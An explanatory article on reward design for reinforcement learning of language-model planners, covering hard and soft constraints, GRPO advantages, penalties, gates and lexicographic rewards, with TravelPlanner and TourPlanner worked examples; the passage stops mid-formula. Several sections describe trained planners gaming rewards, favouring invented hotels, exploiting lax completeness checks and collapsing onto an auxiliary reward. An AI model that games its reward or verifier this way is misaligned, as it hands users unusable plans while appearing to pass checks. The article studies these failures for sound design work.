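# Rewarding feasible and good plans: hard and soft constraints in reinforcement learning of language-model planners

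## Hard and soft constraints on plans, and how a reward trains a planner

Language models now write plans such as holiday itineraries, delivery routes and paths for self-driving cars. Reinforcement learning is one way to make them better planners. The model writes many plans, a program or another model gives each one a score, called a reward, and training makes plans like the high-scoring ones more probable. The reward has to reflect whether a plan is feasible and, if so, how good it is.

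*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reprints a typical request: a three-day trip for one person from Washington to Myrtle Beach, 13 to 15 March 2022, on a budget of $1,400. Suppose a model answers with two itineraries. The first has a sunrise walk on the shore, a different seafood restaurant each evening and two nights in a small pierside guesthouse that does not exist. The second stays under $1,400 and uses a real room, restaurants and sights, but it sends the traveller across town and back for every lunch and picks sights in alphabetical order. The first itinerary is more appealing, but the traveller could only carry out the second.

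A hard constraint is a condition that a plan must meet to be usable, such as naming only hotels that exist. A soft constraint is a measure of quality that a plan can meet to a greater or lesser degree, such as a short route or a good fit with the traveller's tastes. A feasible plan meets every hard constraint. The dull itinerary is feasible, but the guesthouse itinerary is not, despite its charm. A verifier is a program or model that checks whether a plan meets a constraint.

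Bui, Li and Liu (2026), in *HiMAP-Travel*, a system that splits a trip among several copies of one model, put the distinction into symbols. Their hard-constraint function returns 0 or 1 for a plan τ, their soft-constraint function returns any real number, and the ideal planner π solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[C_{\text{soft}}(\tau)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\left(C_{\text{hard}}(\tau)=1\right)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

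This formula maximizes the average quality of the plans while keeping the share of infeasible plans below a small tolerance δ. Higher quality cannot make up for exceeding that tolerance. A training reward, however, is a single number per plan, so the two functions have to be combined into one. Bui and colleagues themselves train on a weighted sum.

Hard checks are usually binary because partial success is worth so little. For example, a check may test whether a hotel is in the database, since an otherwise accurate itinerary is no help to a traveller whose hotel does not exist. A limit makes the result binary even when the quantity is continuous, so under a $1,400 limit a $1,399 plan passes and a $1,401 plan fails. Soft measures have no such cutoff. A day with 12 kilometres of walking is better than one with 15, and 11 would be better still. Hard and soft checks also tend to use different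 kinds of verifier. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) pairs a language model with outside verifiers, or critics. It reserves the hard checks (causal order, timing, resources) for critics that can guarantee a correct verdict, and allows language models to help only with the soft ones, such as style and preference. A reward can still measure how badly a plan violates a hard constraint. The weighted sum in *HiMAP-Travel*, for instance, subtracts a penalty that grows with every dollar of overspending.

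### From scores to a better planner

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can yield different itineraries. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. For each request, the model generates a group of plans and a verifier scores them. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of the better plans slightly more probable and those of the worse plans slightly less probable. It repeats this for the next request with the updated model.

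Unlike in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate finished examples, developers don't give the model a correct itinerary at this stage. They often use both methods. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on 1,198 successful runs by a stronger model, then ran reinforcement learning on about 1,000 further requests.

"Better" needs a point of comparison. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an additional model, typically about as large as the planner, to predict how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, drops the extra model and compares each answer with the others in its group. Wu and colleagues describe GRPO and its variants as the dominant algorithms for training agents, meaning models that act through tools such as a flight search. The comparison takes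 the form of an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of plan i and G is the number of plans in the group. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, Wu and colleagues used 8, and Bui and colleagues used 4.

A planner writes four itineraries for the Myrtle Beach trip, and a verifier gives a reward of 1 to a feasible plan and 0 to any other. If one itinerary passes, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4) ≈ 0.433. The feasible plan gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. (Software that divides by G − 1 under the root gives 1.5 and −0.5 instead.) A positive advantage raises the probability of a plan's tokens, and a negative one lowers it. GRPO clips the size of each update so that a single group cannot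 change the model too much.

With one reward per finished plan, every token in the plan receives the same advantage, which is crude for long tasks. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on successful runs that averaged 9.2 tool calls. If a run of that length ends by booking an invented hotel, the update lowers the probability of its sensible flight search as well as the bad booking.

The formula also discards the absolute size of the rewards. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, because dividing by the standard deviation rescales the gaps of 0.01 and 1 to the same size. If four plans differ only in route length, a trivial saving in distance can affect the model's training as strongly as the difference between a real hotel and an imaginary one would in another group.

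When all four rewards are equal, the group provides no training signal. Each reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so Bui and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and every advantage comes out as zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these silent groups and places most of them among the very easy and very hard prompts. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), a project that trained a model to judge image quality, 3,282 of 20,832 groups (15.75%) were silent. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples new ones until the batch is full. In *MR-IQA-2*, this removed every silent group but required 1.87 times as many sampled answers and about 40% more training time.

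Before any training on trips, the 7-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues used produced a fully valid plan for 0.1% of test requests. At that rate, more than 99% of groups of eight plans would contain only failures, so an all-or-nothing reward would provide almost no training signal. Fine-tuning raised the rate to 19.7%. If all requests were equally difficult, about 17% of groups would still contain only failures. The true share is higher because failures cluster on the hard requests.

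When all four plans are feasible, a feasibility check gives each of them 1, however much they differ in appeal, so the model does not learn to avoid the dull ones. Adding a soft score breaks the tie. It also breaks ties among infeasible plans, where it favours the one with the guesthouse by the pier. Designers disagree about how to handle infeasible plans. Some add the soft score to the hard one, some subtract penalties for violations, and others use a gate, a rule that gives the soft reward only when the plan meets the hard constraints.

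### The TravelPlanner benchmark

Much of the work on training planners uses *TravelPlanner*, a set of 1,225 trip requests that Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) published with scripts that check the answers. A model answers each request in a sandbox, using six search tools to query a closed, unchanging database. The database holds nearly four million records, including 3,827,361 flights, 9,552 restaurants, 5,303 attractions and 5,064 places to stay. The data are only partly realistic, since flight prices are the distance multiplied by a random factor and the team assigned restaurants to cities at random. A hotel counts as real in the benchmark if it is in the database, so a short script can act as the verifier.

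Trips last three, five or seven days and cover one, two or three cities. Easy requests are for one traveller and set only a budget. Medium requests add another requirement and usually more travellers, and hard requests have three requirements from a pool that includes limits on transport. Twenty graduate students wrote a valid plan for every request, so each has at least one solution. Xie and colleagues then reset the budgets to match what those plans cost, which leaves little slack. The requests are split into 45 for training, 180 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

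The scripts apply thirteen checks, which the benchmark divides into two groups.

| Benchmark's label | Check | What the plan must do |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Within sandbox | Name only items in the database |
| Commonsense | Complete information | Leave out nothing essential, such as a night's accommodation |
| Commonsense | Within current city | Keep each day's activities in that day's city or cities |
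| Commonsense | Reasonable city route | Move between cities in a sensible order |
| Commonsense | Diverse restaurants | Repeat no restaurant |
| Commonsense | Diverse attractions | Repeat no attraction |
| Commonsense | Non-conflicting transport | Avoid clashes such as driving one's own car and also flying |
| Commonsense | Minimum nights | Stay as many nights in a row as the accommodation requires |
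| Hard | Budget | Keep the total cost within the stated sum |
| Hard | Room rule | Book only rooms that allow what the traveller needs, such as pets |
| Hard | Room type | Book the requested type, such as an entire or a private room |
| Hard | Cuisine | Include every cuisine the traveller asks for |
| Hard | Transport | Avoid flying or driving where the request rules it out |

TravelPlanner's labels do not follow the definitions above. It calls a constraint "hard" if the user stated it and "commonsense" if the user did not need to. All thirteen are hard constraints in the ordinary sense, because a plan that fails any one of them fails altogether. *FBOS-RL* (2026), a later training method, likewise defines a feasible plan as one that meets every commonsense and every hard constraint. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) instead treats the commonsense constraints as matters of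 style. Some of them do look more like preferences than conditions of feasibility. A traveller can eat twice at the same restaurant, for example, and Xie and colleagues concede that the list rests on their own consensus about what common sense requires.

The checks produce four kinds of score. The delivery rate is the share of requests for which the model produces any plan before it runs out of steps. The micro pass rate is the share of individual checks passed, pooled across all plans. The macro pass rate is the share of plans that pass every check in a group. The final pass rate is the share of test requests whose plan passes every check in all groups. If the guesthouse itinerary has no other fault, it passes seven of the eight commonsense checks (87.5%). Those seven passes count toward the micro rate, but the plan counts as a failure in the commonsense macro rate and the final rate.

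These figures can differ widely. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo all the information it needed, it passed 80.6% of commonsense checks on the test set, but only 15.2% of its plans passed all eight checks, and only 4.4% also met all the user's stated requirements. When the model had to search for the information itself, the final pass rate was 0.6%. A simple program that always chose the cheapest option met all the user's stated requirements in 31.8% of test plans, more often than any of the language models. But none of its plans passed overall, presumably because it chose the same restaurant for every meal.

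A planner could also try to satisfy a verifier by leaving things out. An itinerary without a hotel breaks no room rule and costs less. The same is true of one with an invented hotel, because the benchmark's cost script adds a price only for names it finds in the database. The completeness and sandbox checks prevent this. In the evaluator that Bui and colleagues describe, a plan that fails either check automatically fails the hard group as well. OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University lab that hosts the benchmark, explains on its website that a script cannot look up the price or house rules of something that is missing or made up.

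Scripts differ in how strictly they block omissions. The submission format on OSU NLP Group's *TravelPlanner Leaderboard* accepts a dash for a meal or an attraction that the plan deliberately skips. The completeness rule in *HiMAP-Travel* accepts a dash in any field and rejects only an empty one. Read literally, that rule would accept a dash in place of the hotel, the omission that Xie and colleagues give as their example of a failure. Such a gap matters more in training than in testing, because reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever the script rewards.

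The lab encourages developers to train on the checks, as long as they use only the training requests, and the gains have been large. The 7-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues trained reached a final pass rate of 62.8% on the test set, against 11.8% for Kimi-K2.5, a far larger general-purpose model without that training. *HiMAP-Travel* reached 52.65%. The metrics are still used, for instance in *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (November 2026). On newer tests, invented hotels are no longer the main problem for the strongest models. In *TREK* (July 2026), a harder trip-planning benchmark, GPT-5.6 invented nothing on 94.9% of solvable tasks, but it met all of the traveller's stated and implied needs on only 50.7%, and its plans were feasible in every respect on 46.2%.

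TravelPlanner itself has no score for soft constraints, so the dull Myrtle Beach itinerary would get full marks even though it orders the sights alphabetically and requires a trip across town for lunch every day.

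## Adding, penalising and gating, worked on four plans

An additive reward is a weighted sum of a plan's hard and soft scores:

$$R = w_h\,h + w_s\,s$$

Here h is the share of hard checks that the plan passes, s is its quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and w_h and w_s are weights that the designer picks. An infeasible plan i earns more than a feasible plan f whenever

$$w_s\,(s_i - s_f) \;>\; w_h\,(h_f - h_i)$$

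The left side is the weighted gain in quality, and the right side is the weighted loss on the hard checks. When the gain exceeds the loss, breaking the constraint raises the reward, so training makes the violation more likely.

Suppose a planner writes four itineraries for the Myrtle Beach trip and a verifier runs four hard checks on each. Plan A is the feasible but dull itinerary with lunches across town. Plan B is also feasible and has a somewhat better route. Plan C books the pierside guesthouse that does not exist, so it fails one check. Plan D books the same guesthouse and also repeats a restaurant, so it fails two. The table gives illustrative scores for each plan, then its reward and GRPO advantage under three rules.

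| Plan | Hard score | Soft score | Sum | Advantage | Sum with penalty | Advantage | Strict gate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | −0.96 | 1.4 | 0.98 | 1.4 | 0.86 |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.58 | 1.6 | 1.02 | 1.6 | 1.13 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.7 | 1.35 | −8.3 | −0.97 | 0 | −1.00 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.96 | −8.6 | −1.03 | 0 | −1.00 |

The sum uses weights of 1. The penalty rule subtracts 10 from the sum if the plan fails any check. Under the strict gate, the reward is 1 plus the soft score if the plan is feasible and 0 otherwise.

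### Weighted sums

Plan C gets the highest reward under addition. Compared with Plan B, it gains 0.35 in quality and loses 0.25 on the hard checks, so its reward is 0.1 higher. GRPO widens that gap, giving Plan C an advantage of 1.35 and Plan B 0.58. Plan A, which is dull but usable, gets −0.96, the same as Plan D, which has two violations. The update therefore makes Plan C more probable, despite its invented guesthouse, and Plan A less probable.

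Raising the hard weight, w_h, reverses the order. If w_s stays at 1, Plan B overtakes Plan C once w_h passes 0.35/0.25 = 1.4, and Plan A overtakes Plan C once w_h passes 0.55/0.25 = 2.2. Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, call such a threshold the critical penalty coefficient. The same arithmetic applies to the evolutionary algorithms they studied, which improve a population of candidate solutions by repeated selection and variation.

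Every pair of plans has its own flipping point, and a designer cannot know in advance which plans a model will write. The designer can, however, choose a hard weight that works for the worst pair. With K checks, one violation lowers the reward by at least w_h/K, and a better soft score raises it by at most w_s. A hard weight more than K times the soft weight therefore ranks every feasible plan above every infeasible one. That ratio is above 4 in this example and above 13 for TravelPlanner's thirteen checks.

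Even then, an infeasible plan can get a positive advantage. If w_h is 5 and Plan D fails all four checks instead of two, the rewards become 5.4, 5.6, 4.7 and 0.9. Plan D lowers the group's mean to 4.15, which gives Plan C an advantage of 0.29. Training would again make the guesthouse more probable, this time because Plan D was far worse. This may be useful early in training, since passing three checks out of four is progress for a planner that usually passes one, but later it reinforces a mistake.

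*RVPO* (2026), a method for training on several rewards at once, uses the term "constraint neglect" for the way high scores elsewhere make up for a low score on a strict constraint. It also points out that if a designer adds raw scores, one with a wide range, such as answer length, can swamp a small yes-or-no score for format. GDPO, a variant of GRPO, avoids this by standardising each score separately within the group and then averaging the results. For the four plans, this gives Plan C 0.38 and Plan B 0.20. Plan C still comes first despite being infeasible, because its high scores elsewhere can still make up for its low score on feasibility.

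Searching for good weights by trial and error can fail too. In *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated car to choose lanes on a motorway. The reward combined speed with penalties for changing lanes and for not keeping right. They tried 50 random combinations of weights and averaged ten training runs for each. The cars either drove fast and broke many rules or broke few rules and drove slowly. Their own method, which removes forbidden actions from the car's choices during learning, produced cars that were fast and broke no rules. This requires knowing which actions are forbidden at each step, which is difficult in an itinerary because whether a restaurant booking breaks the budget may depend on a hotel that the model has yet to choose.

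### Penalties

If the weighted sum lets quality outweigh a violation, an obvious remedy is to penalise violations very heavily. The idea comes from mechanics. In *Variational Methods for the Solution of Problems of Equilibrium and Vibrations*, Courant (1943) considers a stretched membrane whose edge is free to move but has springs pulling it back. The total energy includes a term for the edge's displacement, multiplied by the stiffness of the springs. As the stiffness grows without limit, the solution approaches that of a membrane with a clamped edge. Courant concludes that a rigid constraint is the limiting case of a very large restoring force. Optimisation researchers later used the same device to turn a constrained problem into an unconstrained one, by adding a large penalty for each violation and minimising the total.

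A penalty of 10 gives both feasible itineraries a higher reward than either infeasible one. But the advantages of Plans A and B are 0.98 and 1.02, so the update reinforces the dull itinerary almost as strongly as the better one. This is because the penalty raises the group's standard deviation from 0.13 to 4.98, and GRPO divides every difference in reward by the standard deviation. The difference of 0.2 in quality between A and B therefore shrinks to 0.04.

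A still larger penalty does little more to favour feasible plans. *TAP* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to carry out tasks safely, proves that the advantages approach fixed limits once the penalty dominates the group's spread. With two violations among four plans, the limits are 1 for the feasible plans and −1 for the others. Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 therefore barely changes the feasible plans' advantages, but it cuts the gap between A and B to 0.004.

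This loss of detail affects only mixed groups. If all four plans are feasible, no penalty applies, and GRPO scales their differences in quality up to the usual spread. If a planner produced feasible plans 80% of the time and its failures were independent, about 41% of groups of four would be entirely feasible, but only 17% of groups of eight. The planner therefore gets most of its training on quality after it has learned to produce feasible plans reliably. If all four plans are infeasible, the same penalty of 10 is subtracted from every reward and cancels out, so the original sum ranks the plans and the one with the most attractive guesthouse can win again.

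A smaller penalty works better in this example. Subtracting 1 instead of 10 gives the four plans advantages of 0.76, 1.17, −0.66 and −1.27, which puts them in the right order and makes the gap between A and B ten times as wide. Since both scores lie between 0 and 1 and a single violation already subtracts 0.25, any penalty above 0.75 guarantees the right order. A designer can work out this threshold only when the soft score has a known maximum, which a reward for kilometres saved, for example, may not have.

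Older experiments show the effects of setting a penalty too small or too large. In *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, Deb (1998) used an evolutionary algorithm to design a welded beam at the lowest cost within five engineering limits, with 50 runs for each penalty weight. With the smallest weight, 13 runs found no feasible design. With larger weights, every run found one, but in most cases the best design cost over 50% more than the best known one. Deb suggests that the first feasible design scored so much better than the rest that its descendants took over the population before the search found anything cheaper.

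*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) describes reinforcement learning controllers that have to end in a prescribed state. A penalty weight of 100 was too low for the controller to learn this, and a weight of 1,000 made training unstable. The method also raises the advantages of feasible attempts. Raising them by 0.5 worked, but raising them by 1.0, about one standard deviation, let the feasibility label dominate the comparison, and the controller's behaviour collapsed. These comparisons used one random seed, so they are weak evidence for the exact thresholds.

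### Gates

Under a strict gate, soft scores don't affect whether a feasible plan ranks above an infeasible one. In the table's version, Plans A and B get advantages of 0.86 and 1.13, a gap more than six times as wide as under the penalty of 10. Plans C and D both get −1.00. An infeasible plan always gets the lowest possible reward, so its advantage can never be positive.

Without the 1 in "1 plus the soft score", Plans A and B would earn 0.4 and 0.6, with advantages of 0.58 and 1.35. This would separate them more, but a feasible plan with a soft score of 0 would earn no more than an infeasible one. A larger bonus for feasible plans has the same effect as a larger penalty for infeasible ones. *NP-Engine* (2025) trains models on hard combinatorial puzzles, such as finding a route through a network that visits every point once. It rewards a valid solution with its optimality score and gives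 an invalid one −1.5. That rule would give A and B advantages of 0.90 and 1.10 if the four plans kept their soft scores.

The gate also ignores how many violations a plan has. It gives Plan C, with one violation, the same reward as Plan D, with two, so the planner gets no credit for fixing just one of Plan D's. A group in which every plan fails provides no learning signal, because all its rewards are 0. Runarsson and Yao describe a related problem in evolutionary search. When feasible solutions lie in separate regions, infeasible ones can serve as bridges between them, and a rule that rejects everything infeasible makes it hard to get from one region to another.

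Deb's own remedy avoids penalty weights and keeps more of this information. The algorithm compares solutions in pairs. A feasible solution beats an infeasible one, the better of two feasible solutions wins, and of two infeasible solutions the one with the smaller violation wins. To express this as a score, Deb takes the score of the worst feasible solution in the current population and subtracts the size of each infeasible solution's violation. The method needs a population to compare against, and a GRPO group supplies one. Plan A is the worst feasible plan here, at 1.4, so Plan C would get 1.4 − 0.25 = 1.15 and Plan D 0.9. The advantages for Plans A to D are then 0.52, 1.28, −0.43 and −1.38. Both feasible plans rank above the infeasible ones, B ranks above A because of its quality, and C ranks above D because its violation is smaller. In a group with no feasible plan, only the size of the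 violation counts, so a plan gets no credit for qualities such as a charming guesthouse.

However, GRPO's rescaling affects any scheme that gives different rewards to different failures. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents that received a small reward for predictions on top of their task reward. In groups where every attempt failed, only the prediction reward varied, so it alone determined the advantages, regardless of its weight. The agents collapsed into behaviour that was optimal for the prediction reward. Partial credit for hard checks is safer, since passing more checks brings a plan closer to being feasible, but a trivial difference in overspending could still produce a full-sized update. TourPlanner, a travel-planning system, uses a smooth gate that phases in the soft reward as the hard score rises.

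In language models, a well-known early gate concerned safety. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's chat models of that name, uses two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. For an answer g to a prompt p, the combined score is

$$C(g,p)=\begin{cases}H(g,p) & \text{if } S(g,p)\ge 0.15 \text{ and } p \text{ has no safety tag}\\ S(g,p) & \text{in every other case}\end{cases}$$

S is the safety score and H is the helpfulness score. For an ordinary prompt, the reward is H only if S is at least 0.15. Otherwise it is S, so a dangerous answer gets no credit for being helpful.

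This rule doesn't guarantee that a safe answer beats an unsafe one. An answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while a perfectly safe answer to the same prompt with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets only 0.05. Adding a constant to the helpfulness score, as the strict gate does with its 1, would put the safe answer ahead. The verifier was also weak. On Meta's safety test set, the threshold had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so 11% of the answers it flagged were safe and it missed 45% of the unsafe ones. Because a gate is only as strict as its verifier, this is a reason to use gates where a script can check the plan, for example by looking up the hotel.

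### Why a correct ranking does not limit the violation rate

The strict gate ranks every feasible plan above every infeasible one, but a planner trained with it may still produce violations it could have avoided. This is because the planner samples its plans at random, and reinforcement learning trains it to maximise the average reward over those samples.

Suppose a planner can answer the Myrtle Beach request in two ways. The cautious way always gives a feasible plan with a quality of 0.2, which gets a reward of 1.2. The ambitious way recommends a small guesthouse from memory. Its plans have a quality of 1, but the guesthouse exists only 70% of the time. The reward is 2 when the guesthouse exists and 0 when it doesn't, an average of 1.4. A planner that maximises the average reward will therefore choose the ambitious way and send 30% of its travellers to a guesthouse that doesn't exist.

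The two ways break even when the guesthouse is real 60% of the time. More generally, let b be the fixed bonus for a feasible plan, q the quality of the cautious plan and q′ the higher quality of the ambitious one. The ambitious way earns more if its plans are feasible with probability

$$p \;>\; \frac{b+q}{b+q'}$$

In the worst case, q is 0 and q′ is 1, and accepting any violation rate below 1/(b + 1) can raise the expected reward. This threshold is 50% when b = 1, and lowering it to 5% requires b = 19. But a gate with a bonus that large has the same weakness as a large penalty. The advantages of Plans A and B in the original group become 0.99 and 1.01, so the update barely reflects their difference in quality.

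In GRPO, even the large bonus may not be enough to make training favour the cautious plan. With b = 19, suppose a group has three copies of the cautious plan, at 19.2 each, and one ambitious plan. If the guesthouse exists, the ambitious plan earns 20 and gets an advantage of 1.73. If it doesn't, the plan earns 0 and gets −1.73. The two advantages are the same size because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is much smaller in the first case. *TAP* gives the general result that a single violation in a group of G receives an advantage of −√(G − 1) however large the penalty. With a 70% chance of success, the ambitious plan's expected advantage is (0.7 − 0.3) × 1.73 = 0.69, so GRPO makes it more probable, although its average reward is only 14 against 19.2. If GRPO subtracted the mean without dividing, the expected advantage would be −3.9 and training would favour the cautious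 plan.

### Lexicographic order

A lexicographic order ranks plans by feasibility first and uses quality only to break ties. The strict gate produces such an order for single plans, because a plan either is feasible or isn't. A planner, however, has a feasibility rate, which can be anywhere from 0 to 100%. A lexicographic order of planners would compare those rates first and use quality only when they were equal. The cautious planner described above would rank first, because its rate is 100%.

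No single-number reward can produce that order in general. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) starts from the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, which guarantee that a consistent chooser acts as if maximising the average of some score. One of these axioms, continuity, requires a break-even point at which a mixture of a better and a worse outcome is worth exactly as much as something in between (*Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, 2022). The 60% in the example is such a point. The 2025 paper then adds a "safety first" axiom, under which even a tiny chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than any safe alternative. This rules out a break-even point, so it contradicts continuity. Without continuity, plans are ranked by two numbers, first the probability of safety and then, among plans equally likely to be safe, the average quality.

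Taken literally, this order ranks a planner that is feasible 99.9% of the time with an average quality of 0.2 above one that is feasible 99.8% of the time with an average quality of 1, and few travel companies would accept that. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic goals suit only cases where no trade-off is acceptable, and that such cases may be rare in practice. They add that a single-number reward may be enough for a specific task in a known, fixed environment.

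A threshold makes the order more forgiving. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, introduced one with the story of Leibniz's ass, which stands hungry between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, the food on the other may be stolen, and if it guards both, it starves. It has to eat enough to live and, subject to that, lose as few plates as possible. Without a threshold, one more mouthful would outweigh any number of stolen plates, so Gábor and colleagues cap the value of food at the amount needed for survival. Every strategy that keeps the animal alive then ties, and the number of stolen plates decides. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) writes the cap as

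$$\hat{Q}_i^*(\mathbf{s},a)=\min\left(\tau_i,\;Q_i^*(\mathbf{s},a)\right)$$

where Q is the total reward of type i that the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s, and τ is the level that counts as enough.

Gábor and colleagues trained a program to play noughts and crosses with two goals, in order of priority: avoid losing and finish quickly. Against an opponent that moved at random, it learned the right move in every position tested and won in 3.28 moves on average. A program with only the first goal learned 74% of the right moves and took 4.19 moves on average. Much of the difference came from exploration, because the second goal made untried moves look attractive. When the single-goal program was made to explore more, it did about as well.

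The cap complicates learning because standard methods work out the value of one step from the value of the next. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this recursion breaks down with thresholds. They describe earlier thresholded methods as heuristics without guarantees, some of which never reached the goal. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove convergence for a family of lexicographic algorithms. One version improves the first reward until it stops rising, then improves the second while holding the first within a small tolerance of its best level, so the designer doesn't need to know beforehand how safe the agent can become. The proof covers only the agent's final behaviour, and the agent may still violate constraints during training.

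Papers on language models sometimes call a reward "lexicographic" when it doesn't fit the definition. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a model to write scientific ideas, cites Gábor and colleagues for its reward. It scores each idea on nine yes-or-no criteria, five of them primary. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria met. Otherwise, its reward is the total number met out of all nine. An idea that meets every criterion therefore earns 5, less than the 7 earned by one that fails two primary criteria but meets all the rest. The secondary criteria also stop counting once an idea meets four primary criteria, which is when a lexicographic order would start counting them.

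With a 95% threshold on feasibility rates, all planners above that level would count as equally feasible, and quality would decide between them. This is the constrained problem from *HiMAP-Travel*, with δ = 5%, provided that some planner can reach 95%. The best solution may involve chance. If the only options are the cautious and ambitious planning described above, the best planner within the limit is ambitious for one request in six, chosen at random. It violates the constraint 0.3/6 = 5% of the time and has an average quality of 0.33. Shakerinava and colleagues note that constrained problems in general may need such randomised behaviour, whereas lexicographic ones don't.

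A fixed penalty cannot single out that mixture. Suppose the reward is a plan's quality minus a penalty for each violation. At a penalty of 2.67, the two ways of planning earn the same on average, and so does every mixture of them. A lower penalty favours always being ambitious, and a higher one favours always being cautious. According to *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), developers of large models commonly set such weights by hand and keep them fixed during training. Its method instead uses a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while the model violates a constraint too often and falls when it doesn't.

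## TourPlanner: a smooth gate compared with plain addition

A smooth gate phases in the soft reward as a plan passes more hard checks. Designers use it to keep some of the partial credit of a weighted sum while still putting feasibility first. In *TourPlanner*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a travel planner with such a gate and compared it with plain addition.

### The system and its test set

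TourPlanner builds an itinerary in three stages. The first narrows a large database to a short list of candidate places. A language model infers preferences the traveller left unstated, such as the class of hotel, and the system then looks for famous attractions, attractions that resemble the request, and others that the model suggests. It groups them by location and adds hotels and restaurants near the centre of each group.

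In the second stage, four to six agents propose a plan for each day. They are copies of one language model with different roles, such as a history enthusiast, a food blogger and a thrifty manager. The agents score one another's proposals, and agents whose proposals differ most from the rest get more weight. A language model then merges the three best proposals into one.

The last stage is a refiner, a separate model with 30 billion parameters that rewrites the whole itinerary to repair violations and improve its quality. Only the refiner is trained with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues give the example of a four-day trip from Wuhan to Xi'an on a budget of ¥4,100. The draft left the last morning empty and squeezed in an hour at the First Emperor's mausoleum before the flight home. The refiner replaced the mausoleum visit with three hours at the Xi'an Museum in the morning. It also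 moved a restaurant, so the traveller eats hot pot for both lunch and dinner on the second day. This passes the checks because the two restaurants are different.

The training and test requests come from *TripTailor*, a benchmark by Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025). They collected highly rated itineraries for 40 Chinese cities from online travel agencies and had a language model write a matching request for each. The benchmark has 3,145 training requests and 703 test requests, of which 354 are for trips of two or three days and 349 for trips of four to seven. As in TravelPlanner, a plan may use only places in a fixed database, which here holds 5,622 attractions, 89,224 hotels and 422,120 restaurants.

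Unlike TravelPlanner, TripTailor also measures quality, because every request comes with a human plan for comparison. Consecutive stops were 7.3 kilometres apart on average in the human plans and more than 17 kilometres apart in plans by GPT-4o and two other language models. *TRIP-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark that extends TripTailor's data, had to fix problems with formatting, logic and consistency.

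### Six hard checks and three soft scores

The hard reward combines six yes-or-no checks in two groups. The two feasibility checks test whether every hotel, restaurant, attraction, train and flight is in the database, and whether the plan includes essential details such as prices and times. The four rationality checks test whether the plan

- repeats no restaurant,
- repeats no attraction,
- spends a recommended length of time at each attraction, and
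- visits each attraction during its opening hours.

All six are hard constraints in the sense used here, although only the first two carry the name "feasibility". Each check I is 1 if the plan passes and 0 if it fails:

$$S_{\text{feas}}=\frac{I_{\text{sandbox}}+I_{\text{complete}}}{2},\qquad S_{\text{rat}}=\frac{I_{\text{restaurants}}+I_{\text{attractions}}+I_{\text{duration}}+I_{\text{hours}}}{4}$$

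$$R_{\text{hard}}=S_{\text{feas}}+S_{\text{rat}}=2\eta$$

The hard score η runs from 0 to 1, and the hard reward from 0 to 2. Because the two groups count equally but differ in size, an invented hotel costs 0.5 and a repeated restaurant 0.25. (The paper's text describes the hard reward as the average of the two groups, which would halve these amounts, but its formula is the sum.)

The soft reward adds three scores:

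$$R_{\text{soft}}=S_{\text{budget}}+S_{\text{route}}+S_{\text{model}}$$

The budget score depends on the plan's cost C and the traveller's budget B:

$$S_{\text{budget}}=\begin{cases}C/B & \text{if } C\le B\\ \max\left(0,\;1-\dfrac{C-B}{B}\right) & \text{if } C>B\end{cases}$$

The score peaks when the plan spends exactly the budget and falls at the same rate on either side. The Xi'an itinerary costs ¥3,182 against a budget of ¥4,100, which is ¥918 under, so it scores 0.78. An itinerary that went ¥918 over, costing ¥5,018, would also score 0.78.

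The route score compares the average distance between stops with that of the human plan:

$$S_{\text{route}}=\exp\left(-\max\left(0,\;\frac{D_{\text{gen}}}{D_{\text{ref}}}-0.8\right)\right)$$

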